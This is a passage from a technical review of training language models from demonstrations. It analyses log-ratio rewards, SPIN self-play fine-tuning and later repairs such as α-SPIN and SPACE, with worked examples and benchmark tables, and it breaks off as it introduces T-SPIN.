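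However, this comparison changes both the sources of the answers and how they are labelled. A reward model labelled the self-generated pairs for safety, while the GPT-4o pairs are labelled only by which model wrote each answer. A fairer comparison is with pairs that the same reward model picked from a pool of answers by eleven models, so that only the sources differ. Self-generated pairs still gave the safer model in all six cases, but by 2 to 15 percentage points, compared with 29 to 49 points against the GPT-4o pairs. Mixing sources therefore does some harm by itself, but most of the harm seems to require a label that coincides with the source, as it does when demonstrations serve as positives and model outputs as negatives.

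Wang and colleagues also looked for the shortcut. They trained on pairs in which the positive was an answer that people had preferred and the negative was the model's own, which gave an attack success rate of 51 per cent. The rate was 49 per cent after they matched average lengths, 60 after they removed formatting artefacts and 53 after they matched relevance to the prompt. None of these obvious differences explained the problem, so a developer cannot count on fixing it by cleaning the data. Across all their datasets, safety was best when a linear classifier could separate positives from negatives moderately well. Pairs that it could hardly separate also did badly, perhaps because they differed too little in safety.

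These results extend the concern to models larger than GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, but they come from DPO, which trains the policy directly, and a separate reward model might behave differently. Larger models could reduce or worsen the problem, because a larger policy can copy the demonstrator's style more completely, which would leave fewer incidental differences, but a larger reward model can detect subtler ones.

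### What Tuned/Base learns

The ideal Tuned/Base reward is the density ratio for its own two sources:

r(x, y) = log π_tuned(y|x) − log π_base(y|x)

Sun and van der Schaar also computed it directly from the two models' probabilities, and this untrained version beat their trained reward model at every N. However, this version requires keeping both language models in memory, which takes two to three times as much memory as the reward model.

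In this formula, the demonstrations affect the reward only through the fine-tuned model. If the expert often gives a certain kind of answer but fine-tuning did not make it more likely, its reward is zero. The reward also reflects whatever the model did learn from fine-tuning, including GPT-4's verbal habits, so Tuned/Base limits the influence of style to what the small model copied but does not remove it.

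If the base model is the reference and β = 1, KL-penalised reinforcement learning with this reward reproduces the fine-tuned model. Improving on that model requires starting from it and applying the change from base to fine-tuned a second time. In the example with three answers, this moves the probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.885, 0.106, 0.009). Best-of-N selection from the fine-tuned model shifts the probabilities in the same direction. The method assumes that if some fine-tuning was good, more of the same change will be better.

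Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, took this approach with larger models. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 326,000 demonstrations, then ran PPO on prompts from another dataset with the log-ratio as the reward. The average over four benchmarks rose from 29.96 to 32.43. Extending SFT from two passes through the data to six, without PPO, lowered the average to 24.22, so the gain did not come from further training alone. About three-fifths of the gain came from AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over a fixed set of reference answers. The plain win rate rose from 4.6 to 13.2 per cent, but a version that corrects for length rose only from 9.0 to 12.5, so the answers had probably become longer.

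The reward should produce this result. Its average over the fine-tuned model's own samples is the KL divergence from the base model, which adds up token by token, so longer answers tend to get higher rewards. The caps of 48 and 128 tokens kept this bias small in the best-of-N experiment.

Zhang and colleagues encountered the bias when they gave the reward token by token and the answers kept getting longer. They stopped this by giving the whole sum at the final token. But the sum is the same either way, and they did not discount later rewards, so the change cannot have removed the incentive to write longer answers. It more likely changed how PPO's value network assigned credit to individual tokens.

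They also found that the reward generalised poorly when the base model was weak or SFT had overfitted, which is expected if the reward contains only what the model learned in fine-tuning. Rare tokens are another problem. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used log-probability differences to compare Llama and Gemma models, and the long tail of improbable tokens distorted the raw values. A token can be very unlikely under both models but still a thousand times more likely under one than the other. Sampling answers from the fine-tuned model limits this distortion because the model rarely generates such tokens.

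### Choosing the baseline

The negatives in Tuned/Base act as a baseline against which the reward measures progress, and the base model is only one candidate. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a checkpoint from halfway through SFT, so their reward for each token is

r(token) = log π_tuned(token) − log π_half(token)

They started from a proof that SFT is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. On this view, the fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token equals the token's reward plus the change in the expected value of the rest of the answer. When summed over a whole answer, these changes cancel except for a term the policy cannot influence, so the log-probabilities alone could in theory serve as rewards.

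In practice, log-probability rewards favour short answers, because a log-probability is never positive and each extra token lowers the total. Policies trained on these rewards won between 40 and 51 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuned model, so the training usually made the model worse. Subtracting a baseline removes the length penalty.

Li and colleagues chose the baseline by trying checkpoints along the SFT run, and results peaked near the midpoint. They explain that an early checkpoint is too weak, which inflates the rewards and their variance, while a late one is so close to the fine-tuned model that little signal remains. The base model is the earliest checkpoint, and its distance from the fine-tuned model also makes the average reward per token larger. This may be why token-level rewards led to runaway length for Zhang and colleagues but not for Li and colleagues. However, the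 algorithms also differed, as Li and colleagues used REINFORCE, which does not use PPO's second network.

They tested the method on four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 100,000 demonstrations and the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared the results with the fine-tuned model's answers on three benchmarks:

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
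| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% |

Giving the same total reward only at the end of the answer did worse in every case, and on Mistral it fell below 50 per cent on all three benchmarks. An example from Li and colleagues suggests why token-level rewards help. They changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2 in a problem about overtime pay. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little on most other tokens, so training could penalise the mistake without penalising the correct steps around it.

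The gains are real but moderate, and they depend on one model's judgement. They are also slightly inflated if the midpoint was chosen on the same benchmarks, although using a single setting for four models leaves little room for tuning. The experiment supports the log-ratio as a useful reward, but it doesn't test the argument about sources because it doesn't compare the halfway checkpoint with a reward model trained on demonstrations.

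*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) applies the idea of a matched baseline to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger teacher. It uses the log-ratio of the teacher to a reference model as the reward, and a scaling factor above one pushes the student past ordinary imitation. When the teacher is much stronger than the student, the best reference may be the teacher's own base model before reinforcement learning. The ratio then isolates what that training added and leaves out differences between the two model families. This applies the reasoning behind Tuned/Base to the teacher, but it requires access to the teacher's base model and more computation.

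A developer who has only the expert's text cannot compute such a ratio. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) offers another way to limit the influence of the source. Its method, PARED, keeps the demonstrations as positives and the policy's samples as negatives, but the reward depends only on a small, fixed set of interpretable features of the answer. An odd preference for certain verbs therefore cannot affect the reward unless someone has made verbs a feature, but neither can any strength of the expert's answers that the features don't capture. VARL, a method for bug fixing and stories, instead strips surface features from the answers before discrimination.

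## SPIN: negatives regenerated by the latest model

The log-ratio rewards in the previous section measured progress from a fixed baseline, such as the base model or a halfway checkpoint. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also uses a log-ratio, but after each round of training, the latest model generates the new negatives and becomes the baseline for the next reward. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* as a way to get more out of demonstrations already used for SFT.

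In each round, the current model, π_t, writes an answer to every prompt in the demonstration set. Training then adjusts a copy of π_t to favour each demonstration over the answer π_t gave to the same prompt. The adjusted copy, π_next, becomes the current model and writes the next negatives. The demonstrations never change, and nobody labels or scores an answer.

### From two players to one loss

Chen and colleagues derive SPIN from a game in which an opponent writes answers and a main player scores them with a function f. The main player maximises the average of f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻), the gap between the scores of a demonstration y⁺ and the opponent's answer y⁻ to the same prompt x. This average has no upper limit, since doubling f doubles it. Chen and colleagues therefore pass the gap through the pairwise loss, also called the logistic loss.

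The opponent tries to write answers that f scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_t. This is KL-penalised reinforcement learning with π_t as the reference model, so the opponent's best reply is proportional to π_t(y|x) · exp( f(x, y) / β ). For an arbitrary f, there may be no language model with exactly that distribution. Chen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the main player choose only functions of the form

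f(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )

where π is a language model. Suppose training settles on π = π_next. Then exp(f/β) is π_next/π_t, the two copies of π_t cancel, and the opponent's best reply is π_next itself. The opponent therefore needs no training of its own, because copying the main player's weights already gives the best reply. Putting this f into the pairwise loss gives

L_SPIN = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π_t(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π_t(y⁻|x) ) )

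At the start of a round π equals π_t, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693.

### How SPIN differs from DPO

Within one round, SPIN's loss is the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and π_t as the reference model. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss, but SPIN's self-play setup also allows other convex, decreasing losses. DPO needs someone to compare the answers and normally runs once against a fixed reference model. SPIN assumes that the demonstration is the better answer, and it replaces both the negatives and the reference model after every round.

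In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also wrote that DPO requires the preferred answer to be better in each pair, while SPIN requires only that the demonstrations as a whole be distinguishable from the model's answers. This is fair if the goal is imitation, because once the model matches the demonstrator, any given answer appears as a positive as often as a negative, and the two effects cancel. But a developer usually wants better answers, and when the model's answer is the better one, the loss still pushes that answer's probability down. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the implicit reward can overfit such pairs, since SPIN does not limit how large the reward becomes.

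### What the theorem proves

The main theorem is that if π_t already matches the demonstrator, it is a global minimum of the loss for that round, so training need not change it. Every pair of answers is then equally likely to occur in either order. Because the loss is convex, a gap in scores that lowers the loss for one order raises it at least as much for the other, so no change to the model can bring the average loss below 0.693.

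The theorem also has a converse. If π_t does not match the demonstrator, then for a small enough β the demonstrator's distribution has a lower loss than π_t, so π_t does not minimize the loss.

Both halves assume that the loss is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly. They also apply only to the global minimum of the loss averaged over the full distributions, but real training uses limited data and stops early.

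Even with these assumptions, the theorem only identifies where the process can stop. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that SPIN "naturally converges" to the demonstrator, which can be checked using their second theorem. For the logistic loss, if a language model can represent the result, an ideal round follows the rule for a matched reference model, π_next ∝ π_t · ( p / π_t )^(1/β), which gives the demonstrator at β = 1. For other values, each ideal round multiplies the difference between any two answers' log density ratios, log(p/π_t), by 1 − 1/β. At β = 2, the difference halves every round. At β = 0.5, it changes sign every round but stays the same size. At β = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used in all but their last round, it changes sign and becomes nine times larger. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for β of at least 1, where each round removes at least a fraction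 1/β of the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model.

In the example with three answers, the demonstrator's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the fine-tuned model's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). One ideal round at β = 0.1 would raise the model's probability of A, the right and well-written answer, to 99.96 per cent. The demonstrator would then give C, the wrong answer, thousands of times as often as the updated model, so the next ideal round would make the model answer C almost every time. The experiments showed no swings this large, presumably because two passes through the data at a low learning rate end far from the minimum. If so, SPIN stayed stable at β = 0.1 because training was incomplete, and the theorem explains little of that stability.

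The theorem also gives no reason to prefer SPIN to SFT. As Zeng and colleagues note in their tutorial, minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model, which is also lowest when the two match. Any advantage of SPIN must therefore come from limited data and imperfect optimisation. One plausible source is that SPIN directly lowers the probability of answers the model writes, while SFT does so only as a side effect of raising the probability of the demonstrations.

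### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues started from a Zephyr-7B model that Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts from it, using only the first exchange of each dialogue. The paper often calls the demonstrations human data, but UltraChat's creators generated the dialogues with OpenAI's Turbo language models.

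The experiments ran for four rounds, numbered 0 to 3 in the paper and 1 to 4 here, with two passes through the data in each. Refreshing the negatives took fairly little compute. On eight A100 GPUs, generating 50,000 answers took 1.45 hours per round, while training took 4.3 hours in the first round and 8.6 in each later one.

The first six columns below are tests from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. ARC, Winogrande and HellaSwag mainly test commonsense reasoning, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores conversations out of ten.

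| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 | 6.78 |
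| SPIN, round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 | – |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | 57.23 | – |
| DPO on preference data | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | 61.31 | – |

The extra epoch of SFT lowered the average score, so SPIN's five-point gain did not come merely from training on the demonstrations again. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of the gain, while scores on Winogrande and MMLU fell slightly.

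The shrinking gains, from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the last, may be due to the training settings. Chen and colleagues read them as a sign that the model had reached its limit, but they also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round on and raised β from 0.1 to 5 in the fourth. A pair almost stops affecting training once its reward gap reaches about 5, which takes a difference of 50 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1 but only 1 at β = 5. The last round was therefore unlikely to move the model far.

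The DPO model started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked. SPIN used no preference labels, yet it came within about half a point of the DPO model's leaderboard average after one round and passed it after two. This is a strong leaderboard result but weaker evidence of chat quality, which the preference data mainly target, and the paper's table of MT-Bench scores leaves out the DPO model. The two kinds of data seem to complement each other, since running DPO after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average again. Chen and colleagues report a new average of 64.05, although the six scores they list average 64.74.

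Some of the sample answers suggest what the model learned. Asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the fine-tuned model made up exact percentages, while the demonstration opened with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages. On a question about economic growth in Horsham, the model still gave the disclaimer after three rounds, but followed it with precise growth forecasts attributed to a 2019 report. The demonstration contained no such figures. These are only two examples, but in the second the model seems to have learned the demonstration's opening phrase more reliably than its caution.

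Later results on newer models are much weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues reran SPIN with the official code as a baseline for their own method, on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and an instruction-following Mistral-7B, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples. Averaged over ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande, three rounds of SPIN ended within 0.2 points of plain SFT on all three models, and slightly below it on Qwen3-4B. That average leaves out the two tests on which SPIN originally gained the most. On one of them, GSM8K, SPIN beat SFT by only 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral, compared with a gain of 12.2 points over the fine-tuned model in 2024. SPIN may help a model less if it has already had extensive training of other kinds. Researchers also have little incentive to tune a baseline they hope to beat, so the rerun may understate what SPIN can do.

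### Fresh negatives or more training

To test whether the later rounds were necessary, Chen and colleagues continued the first round for more epochs on the same 50,000 pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and the model never matched the one from the second round. First-round scores did rise as the number of pairs grew from 14,000 to 26,000 and then 50,000.

This supports running several rounds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh negatives. The second round also reset the reference model to the first round's model, which let the policy move further from its starting point at the same penalty. It also used twice as many pairs, because Chen and colleagues added the new negatives to the first round's. A cleaner test would have reset the reference model and added 50,000 more negatives from the original fine-tuned model.

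The experiments also differ from the theory because they reuse old negatives. The paper's algorithm and theorems use negatives from the latest model only, but its description of the experiments mentions the combined set. The instructions for the code that Chen and colleagues released also combine the current and previous sets. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes the negative generator an even mixture of the last two models, while the loss still uses only the latest one as the reference.

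With this mixture, further training can move a model away from the demonstrator after the two match. Suppose β = 1 and the first round takes the fine-tuned model in the three-answer example to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Half of the next negatives still come from the fine-tuned model, so the generator's probabilities are (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The ideal reward therefore still favours A, and the next policy overshoots to about (0.783, 0.153, 0.064). Overshooting may be useful if A is the best answer, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The older negatives are usually kept for stability, and later work on repairing SPIN tests that reason directly.

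### A reward that changes every round

After a round of SPIN, the implicit reward is β · log( π_next(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ), which measures how much that round changed the probability of an answer. A good answer whose log-probability is −40 both before and after the round gets a reward of zero. With β = 0.1, a poor answer whose log-probability rises from −70 to −60 gets a reward of 1.0, although it is still far less likely than the good one.

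The same answer can therefore score differently in each round. With β = 1 and negatives from the latest model only, the first ideal round in the three-answer example gives A, B and C rewards of 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. The model then matches the demonstrator, so all three rewards are zero in the second round. A developer who kept only the second reward couldn't use it to tell the right answers from the wrong one, even though the policy is as good as the demonstrations can make it. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes SPIN's instability to this loss of signal.

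For the same reason, the reward can fall even when training is working, and a bad answer can have a high reward. Developers also can't compare scores from different rounds, especially if β has changed. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5, the same change in log-probability produced fifty times the reward.

A developer can recover a fixed baseline by keeping the original model. If we divide each round's reward by its β and add the results, the intermediate models cancel:

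log( π_1 / π_0 ) + log( π_2 / π_1 ) + … + log( π_T / π_(T−1) ) = log( π_T / π_0 )

The sum compares SPIN's final model with the fine-tuned model that started the first round, so it no longer depends on which round came last. It has the same form and the same limitation as the untrained log-ratio that Sun and van der Schaar computed, which compares the fine-tuned model with the base model.

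## Repairs to SPIN: α-SPIN, SPACE and T-SPIN

In the original experiments, SPIN's average score rose in every round. Researchers who later reran it often saw scores peak after two or three rounds and then fall. They attributed the drop to SPIN's loss, which they thought stops guiding the model once its answers resemble the demonstrations. That explanation is mostly wrong, but some of the repairs based on it do raise scores.

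### Scores that peak and fall

Wang and colleagues, who proposed SPACE, ran SPIN for five rounds on the base model Mistral-7B with 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat200k. The average score over ten benchmarks started at 48.42, peaked at 49.33 in the third round (their iteration 2, counting from 0) and ended at 48.57. Largely the same researchers reran SPIN for *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which introduced T-SPIN. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran it on two other models in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*. The benchmarks differ between papers, so the averages below are comparable only within a row.

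| SPIN rerun | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Zephyr-7B, Wang and colleagues | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Mistral-7B, *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Zephyr-7B, *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
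| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Li and colleagues | 56.28 | 57.13 | 57.26 | 57.47 | 57.61 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues | 63.93 | 64.82 | 64.73 | 64.80 | 64.88 | – |

Some of these drops may be noise. In the two Mistral-7B runs, the GSM8K score after the second round was 32.85 in one paper and 39.67 in the other, although both papers report 37.68 for the untrained model. A seven-point difference on one benchmark changes a ten-benchmark average by 0.7, nearly all of the drop from 49.33 to 48.57. The drop on Zephyr-7B seems more likely to be real, because it starts after the third round in both papers.

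The last two rows show almost no decline. Li and colleagues followed the official SPIN code, which trains on negatives from the two latest models. The runs in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* used negatives from only the latest model, and Wang and colleagues' description suggests theirs did too. Discarding old negatives may therefore cause part of the decline. But the starting models also differ, and the original recipe lowers the learning rate in later rounds.

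### Does the loss become constant?

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's answers coming to resemble the demonstrations as it improves. In the extreme case, the negative is identical to the demonstration. The two scores are then equal for any model, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.693. Since every model is optimal under this loss, training can drift in any direction.

This is true of a pair of identical texts. But such a pair has no gradient and does no harm by itself, and the whole loss becomes constant only if the two texts are identical in every pair. That doesn't happen when the model matches the demonstrator, because the two draw their answers independently, even though they draw from the same distribution. If both give the answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they agree 54 per cent of the time. With answers several hundred tokens long, they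 would almost never agree.

In the pairs that differ, the loss still depends on the model. Suppose training changes a matched model so that A scores 1 above B. The loss falls to 0.313 when A is the demonstration and rises to 1.313 when B is. Both orders are equally common, so the average loss is 0.813, which is higher than the 0.693 it gives when A and B score equally.

SPIN's main theorem already shows, by Jensen's inequality, that the average loss cannot fall below 0.693. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, the average equals 0.693 only if the gap is zero in every pair. This requires the new model to multiply the probability of every answer by the same factor. Probabilities sum to one, so that factor is one and the model is unchanged.

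The previous model is therefore the only optimum, as the formula of Chen and colleagues for an ideal round also implies.

A misstated formula may have contributed to the mistake. Wang and colleagues write SPIN's objective as the loss of the demonstration's reward minus the loss of the output's reward. With that objective, the two average losses cancel for every model once the distributions match, so their diagnosis would be correct. But Chen and colleagues apply the loss to the difference between the rewards. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* gives the correct formula, but it also argues only from the case of identical texts.

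### Flat losses and falling probabilities

A weaker version of the diagnosis does hold, because the loss is nearly flat, though not constant, near the optimum when β is small. A score gap of d raises the average loss there by about d²/8, where d is β times the change in the difference between two log-probabilities. A one-nat change in that difference raises the loss by 0.12 at β = 1 but by only 0.001 at β = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used in most rounds.

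When the loss is flat, chance pairings in the training data can move the model far from the optimum. The training set contains one demonstration and one or two outputs per prompt. Even if the model already matches the demonstrator, the demonstration for some prompt may happen to be B and the output A, and training then pushes B above A. Other prompts would produce the opposite pair just as often, but a model with billions of parameters can fit each prompt separately, so these errors need not cancel out. The random push from a limited sample is proportional to β, while the pull back towards the optimum is proportional to β². If training ran to convergence, these errors would move the model about ten times as far at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

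SPIN can also make the demonstrations less likely. Wang and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards in its first round and found that the gap grew while both rewards fell, because the reward of the model's outputs fell faster. Suppose the log-probability of a demonstration drops from −40 to −45 and that of an output from −40 to −70. At β = 0.1 the gap is 2.5, and the pairwise loss falls from 0.693 to 0.079 even though the demonstration has become less likely. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be neither demonstrations nor sampled outputs. This shift may well contribute to the later decline in benchmark scores, but it begins in the first round, when scores usually rise, so it can't be the full explanation.

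*Triplets Better Than Pairs* found that in the second and third rounds, demonstrations had higher rewards than the model's own outputs but lower log-probabilities on average. The two measures disagreed in this way in nearly half of the pairs. The paper treats this as a fault because a model generates text according to its probabilities, not its rewards. But even a model that matched the demonstrator perfectly would assign the demonstration a lower probability than its own output about half the time. The lower average is stronger evidence of a fault, although longer demonstrations could also produce it, because log-probabilities add up over tokens.

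### Negatives from older models: α-SPIN

Alami and colleagues tried to stabilise SPIN in 2024, before the vanishing gap was diagnosed. Their method, α-SPIN, changes both the source of the negatives and the reference model.

For the negatives, they compared the latest model, the two latest models, and all past models in equal shares. The last option borrows from fictitious play in game theory, where each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, players who respond only to the opponent's last move keep cycling through the three moves. If they respond to all the opponent's past moves, the frequencies of their own moves approach one third each, which is the best strategy. The hope is that a language model won't return to an old fault if answers with that fault remain among the negatives. The analogy is loose, because the guarantee for fictitious play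 applies to the average of all the strategies played, while a developer normally deploys only the last model.

The new reference model comes from adding a second KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the base model. The two penalties, with weights α and 1 − α, are equivalent to a single penalty with this reference model:

π_ref(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^α · π_base(y|x)^(1−α)

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. In the three-answer example, suppose the latest model matches the demonstrator at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the base model is at (0.05, 0.15, 0.8). With α = 0.95, the reference model is about (0.666, 0.214, 0.120). If the negatives come from the latest model only, the ideal reward is zero for every answer, so an ideal round moves the policy to this reference model, slightly away from the demonstrator. The penalty makes training more stable but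 loses some accuracy. Alami and colleagues found that with α below 0.8, the policy stayed too close to the base model to improve much, so they reported results only for α = 0.95.

α-SPIN does not sample its negatives from the geometric mixture, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. Sampling from the mixture is hard because mixing and normalising the two models' probabilities token by token gives a different distribution over whole answers. Alami and colleagues trained a separate sampler for the mixture but concluded that it needed more work.

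They tested α-SPIN on Gemma-2B, a small base model, updating only a small set of added weights. From the second round on, they trained every version on 100,000 pairs, so the comparison below varies the source of the negatives but not their number.

| Negatives from | Average, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | GSM8K, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 | 18.20 | 17.66 | 18.12 |
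| Two latest models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 | 19.33 | 20.39 | 21.23 |

The second and third rounds barely raised the average score when negatives came only from the latest model, but raised it by about a point when they came from two models. GSM8K accounted for a third of that rise. The first round provides a rough check on noise, since only the base model existed then and the two versions were identical. Their averages in that round differ by 0.02 and their GSM8K scores by 1.13. The final averages differ by 0.91, which is probably a real difference, though it comes from one run on one small model.

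This result fits the official code's stability better than the theory, in which older negatives make an ideal round overshoot the demonstrator. A real round at a low learning rate stops far short of the ideal, and in that case older negatives may provide a clearer signal about what to avoid.

The evidence for using all past models is much weaker. Alami and colleagues compared that version on MT-Bench and called the results promising from the third round on. With α-SPIN, it scored slightly higher on writing, humanities and STEM questions and slightly lower on reasoning. With ordinary SPIN, the gains in writing, role-play and STEM were larger. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so a few unusual answers could produce these differences.

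### A binary loss: SPACE

SPACE keeps SPIN's cycle of generating negatives and retraining, but it replaces the pairwise loss with the binary loss, using log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) as the reward. A lower reward on a demonstration therefore raises the loss, regardless of the reward on the output. In the earlier example, the demonstration lost 5 nats and the output lost 30, which lowered SPIN's loss. The same change would raise the SPACE loss from 1.386 to 5.007, almost entirely because of the demonstration. Wang and colleagues found that the reward on demonstrations rose during the first round of SPACE and hovered around zero in the next two.

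Their derivation also shows how an ideal round ends. The update to an answer's log-probability is proportional to p(y) − π(y), the demonstrator's probability minus the model's, so it vanishes when the two match. (The theorem in the main text has π_t where the appendix has π. With π_t, the update would never stop.)

Wang and colleagues also prove that SPACE leaves a model unchanged once it matches the demonstrator. In the proof, they infer from matching distributions that the negative equals the demonstration, the same step that misled them about SPIN. The step is harmless for SPACE because the loss is a sum of two separate averages, so it doesn't matter which demonstration is paired with which output. SPIN's loss does depend on the pairing, so replacing independent answers with identical ones changes the result.

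In theory, then, SPACE is no more stable than SPIN at β = 1, because with unlimited data an ideal round of either method takes the model to the demonstrator. SPACE has no β to set, which amounts to fixing it at 1, whereas SPIN at β = 0.1 has a target far beyond the demonstrator. Comparing SPACE with SPIN at β = 0.1 would therefore change both the loss and the target. Also running SPIN at β = 1 would separate their effects.

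On Mistral-7B, the average rose from 48.42 to 50.18, 51.48, 51.83, 52.03 and finally 52.43, about three points above SPIN's best round. Three-quarters of the gain came from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. Mistral-7B had not been fine-tuned before, so ordinary SFT would also have helped it, but Wang and colleagues found that two rounds of SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations beat SFT with 200,000.

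SPACE's advantage over SPIN was smaller on Zephyr-7B, which had already undergone SFT. In the third round, SPACE scored 48.46 and SPIN scored 48.25. By the fifth round, SPACE had risen to 49.00 and SPIN had fallen to 47.26, a gap of 1.74 points. More than half of that gap came from GSM8K, and SPIN remained ahead on TruthfulQA.

Wang and colleagues also built self-play versions of two other losses that depend only on a gap, IPO and SimPO. On Mistral-7B, the IPO version stayed within 0.3 points of the starting average. The SimPO version peaked at 49.33 in the second round and fell to 48.52 by the fourth. Its reported fifth-round average is 49.36, but that includes an MMLU-Pro score of 39.40, and every earlier round scored about 30. If 39.40 is a misprint for 29.40, the average is 48.36. These results fit the claim that gap losses do worse in self-play, but they don't show that a vanishing gap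 is the reason, because there are other differences, such as the SimPO version's lack of a reference model.

### More negatives or newer ones

Wang and colleagues tested whether SPACE needs new negatives or only more training. They trained the first-round model for more epochs on the same negatives. Its performance improved, then levelled off below that of the second-round model, which had trained for two epochs on regenerated negatives.

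Chen and colleagues found the same for SPIN, but their second round used twice as many pairs as their first. SPACE uses 50,000 demonstrations and 50,000 negatives in every round, so the amount of data can't explain its result, but the change of reference model might. By the end of a round, the model classifies many answers confidently, and those answers hardly affect training any more. A new reference model resets every reward to zero, which restores the gradient even before the new negatives have any effect.

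A developer can also generate several negatives for each demonstration. By the error formula for noise that matches the data, going from one negative to three would lower the squared error from 2 to 1.33 times the minimum, and going from three to seven would lower it only to 1.14 times. The experiment on Mistral-7B shows a similar pattern of diminishing returns:

| Negatives per demonstration | Average, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Generation, hours per round | Training, hours per round |
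|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 0.83 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 6.20 | 12.23 |

Extra negatives gave the model a better start, but the advantage had disappeared by the third round. In this experiment, they were also a less efficient use of computing time than running more rounds with fresh negatives. On the same eight H100 GPUs, two rounds with one negative took 8.1 hours and reached 51.48. One round with three negatives took 11.3 hours and reached 51.25, and one round with seven took 18.4 hours and reached 51.06. In about the time taken by the seven-negative round, a developer could run all five rounds with one negative and reach 52.43.

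The averages also hide a trade-off between skills. In the second round, moving from one negative to seven raised the IFEval score from 31.51 to 40.64 but lowered GSM8K from 45.41 to 41.32. The theory doesn't predict this because it covers error in the fitted distribution, not performance on individual benchmarks. A developer who cares mainly about mathematics might prefer one negative even if the extra computation weren't a concern.

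### A second comparison: T-SPIN

T-SPIN accepts that the gap between demonstrations and outputs will shrink, and adds a comparison that should stay informative. Besides the demonstration y⁺ and the latest model's output y_t, each training example contains an answer y₀ from the initial model. With the default settings, the loss is

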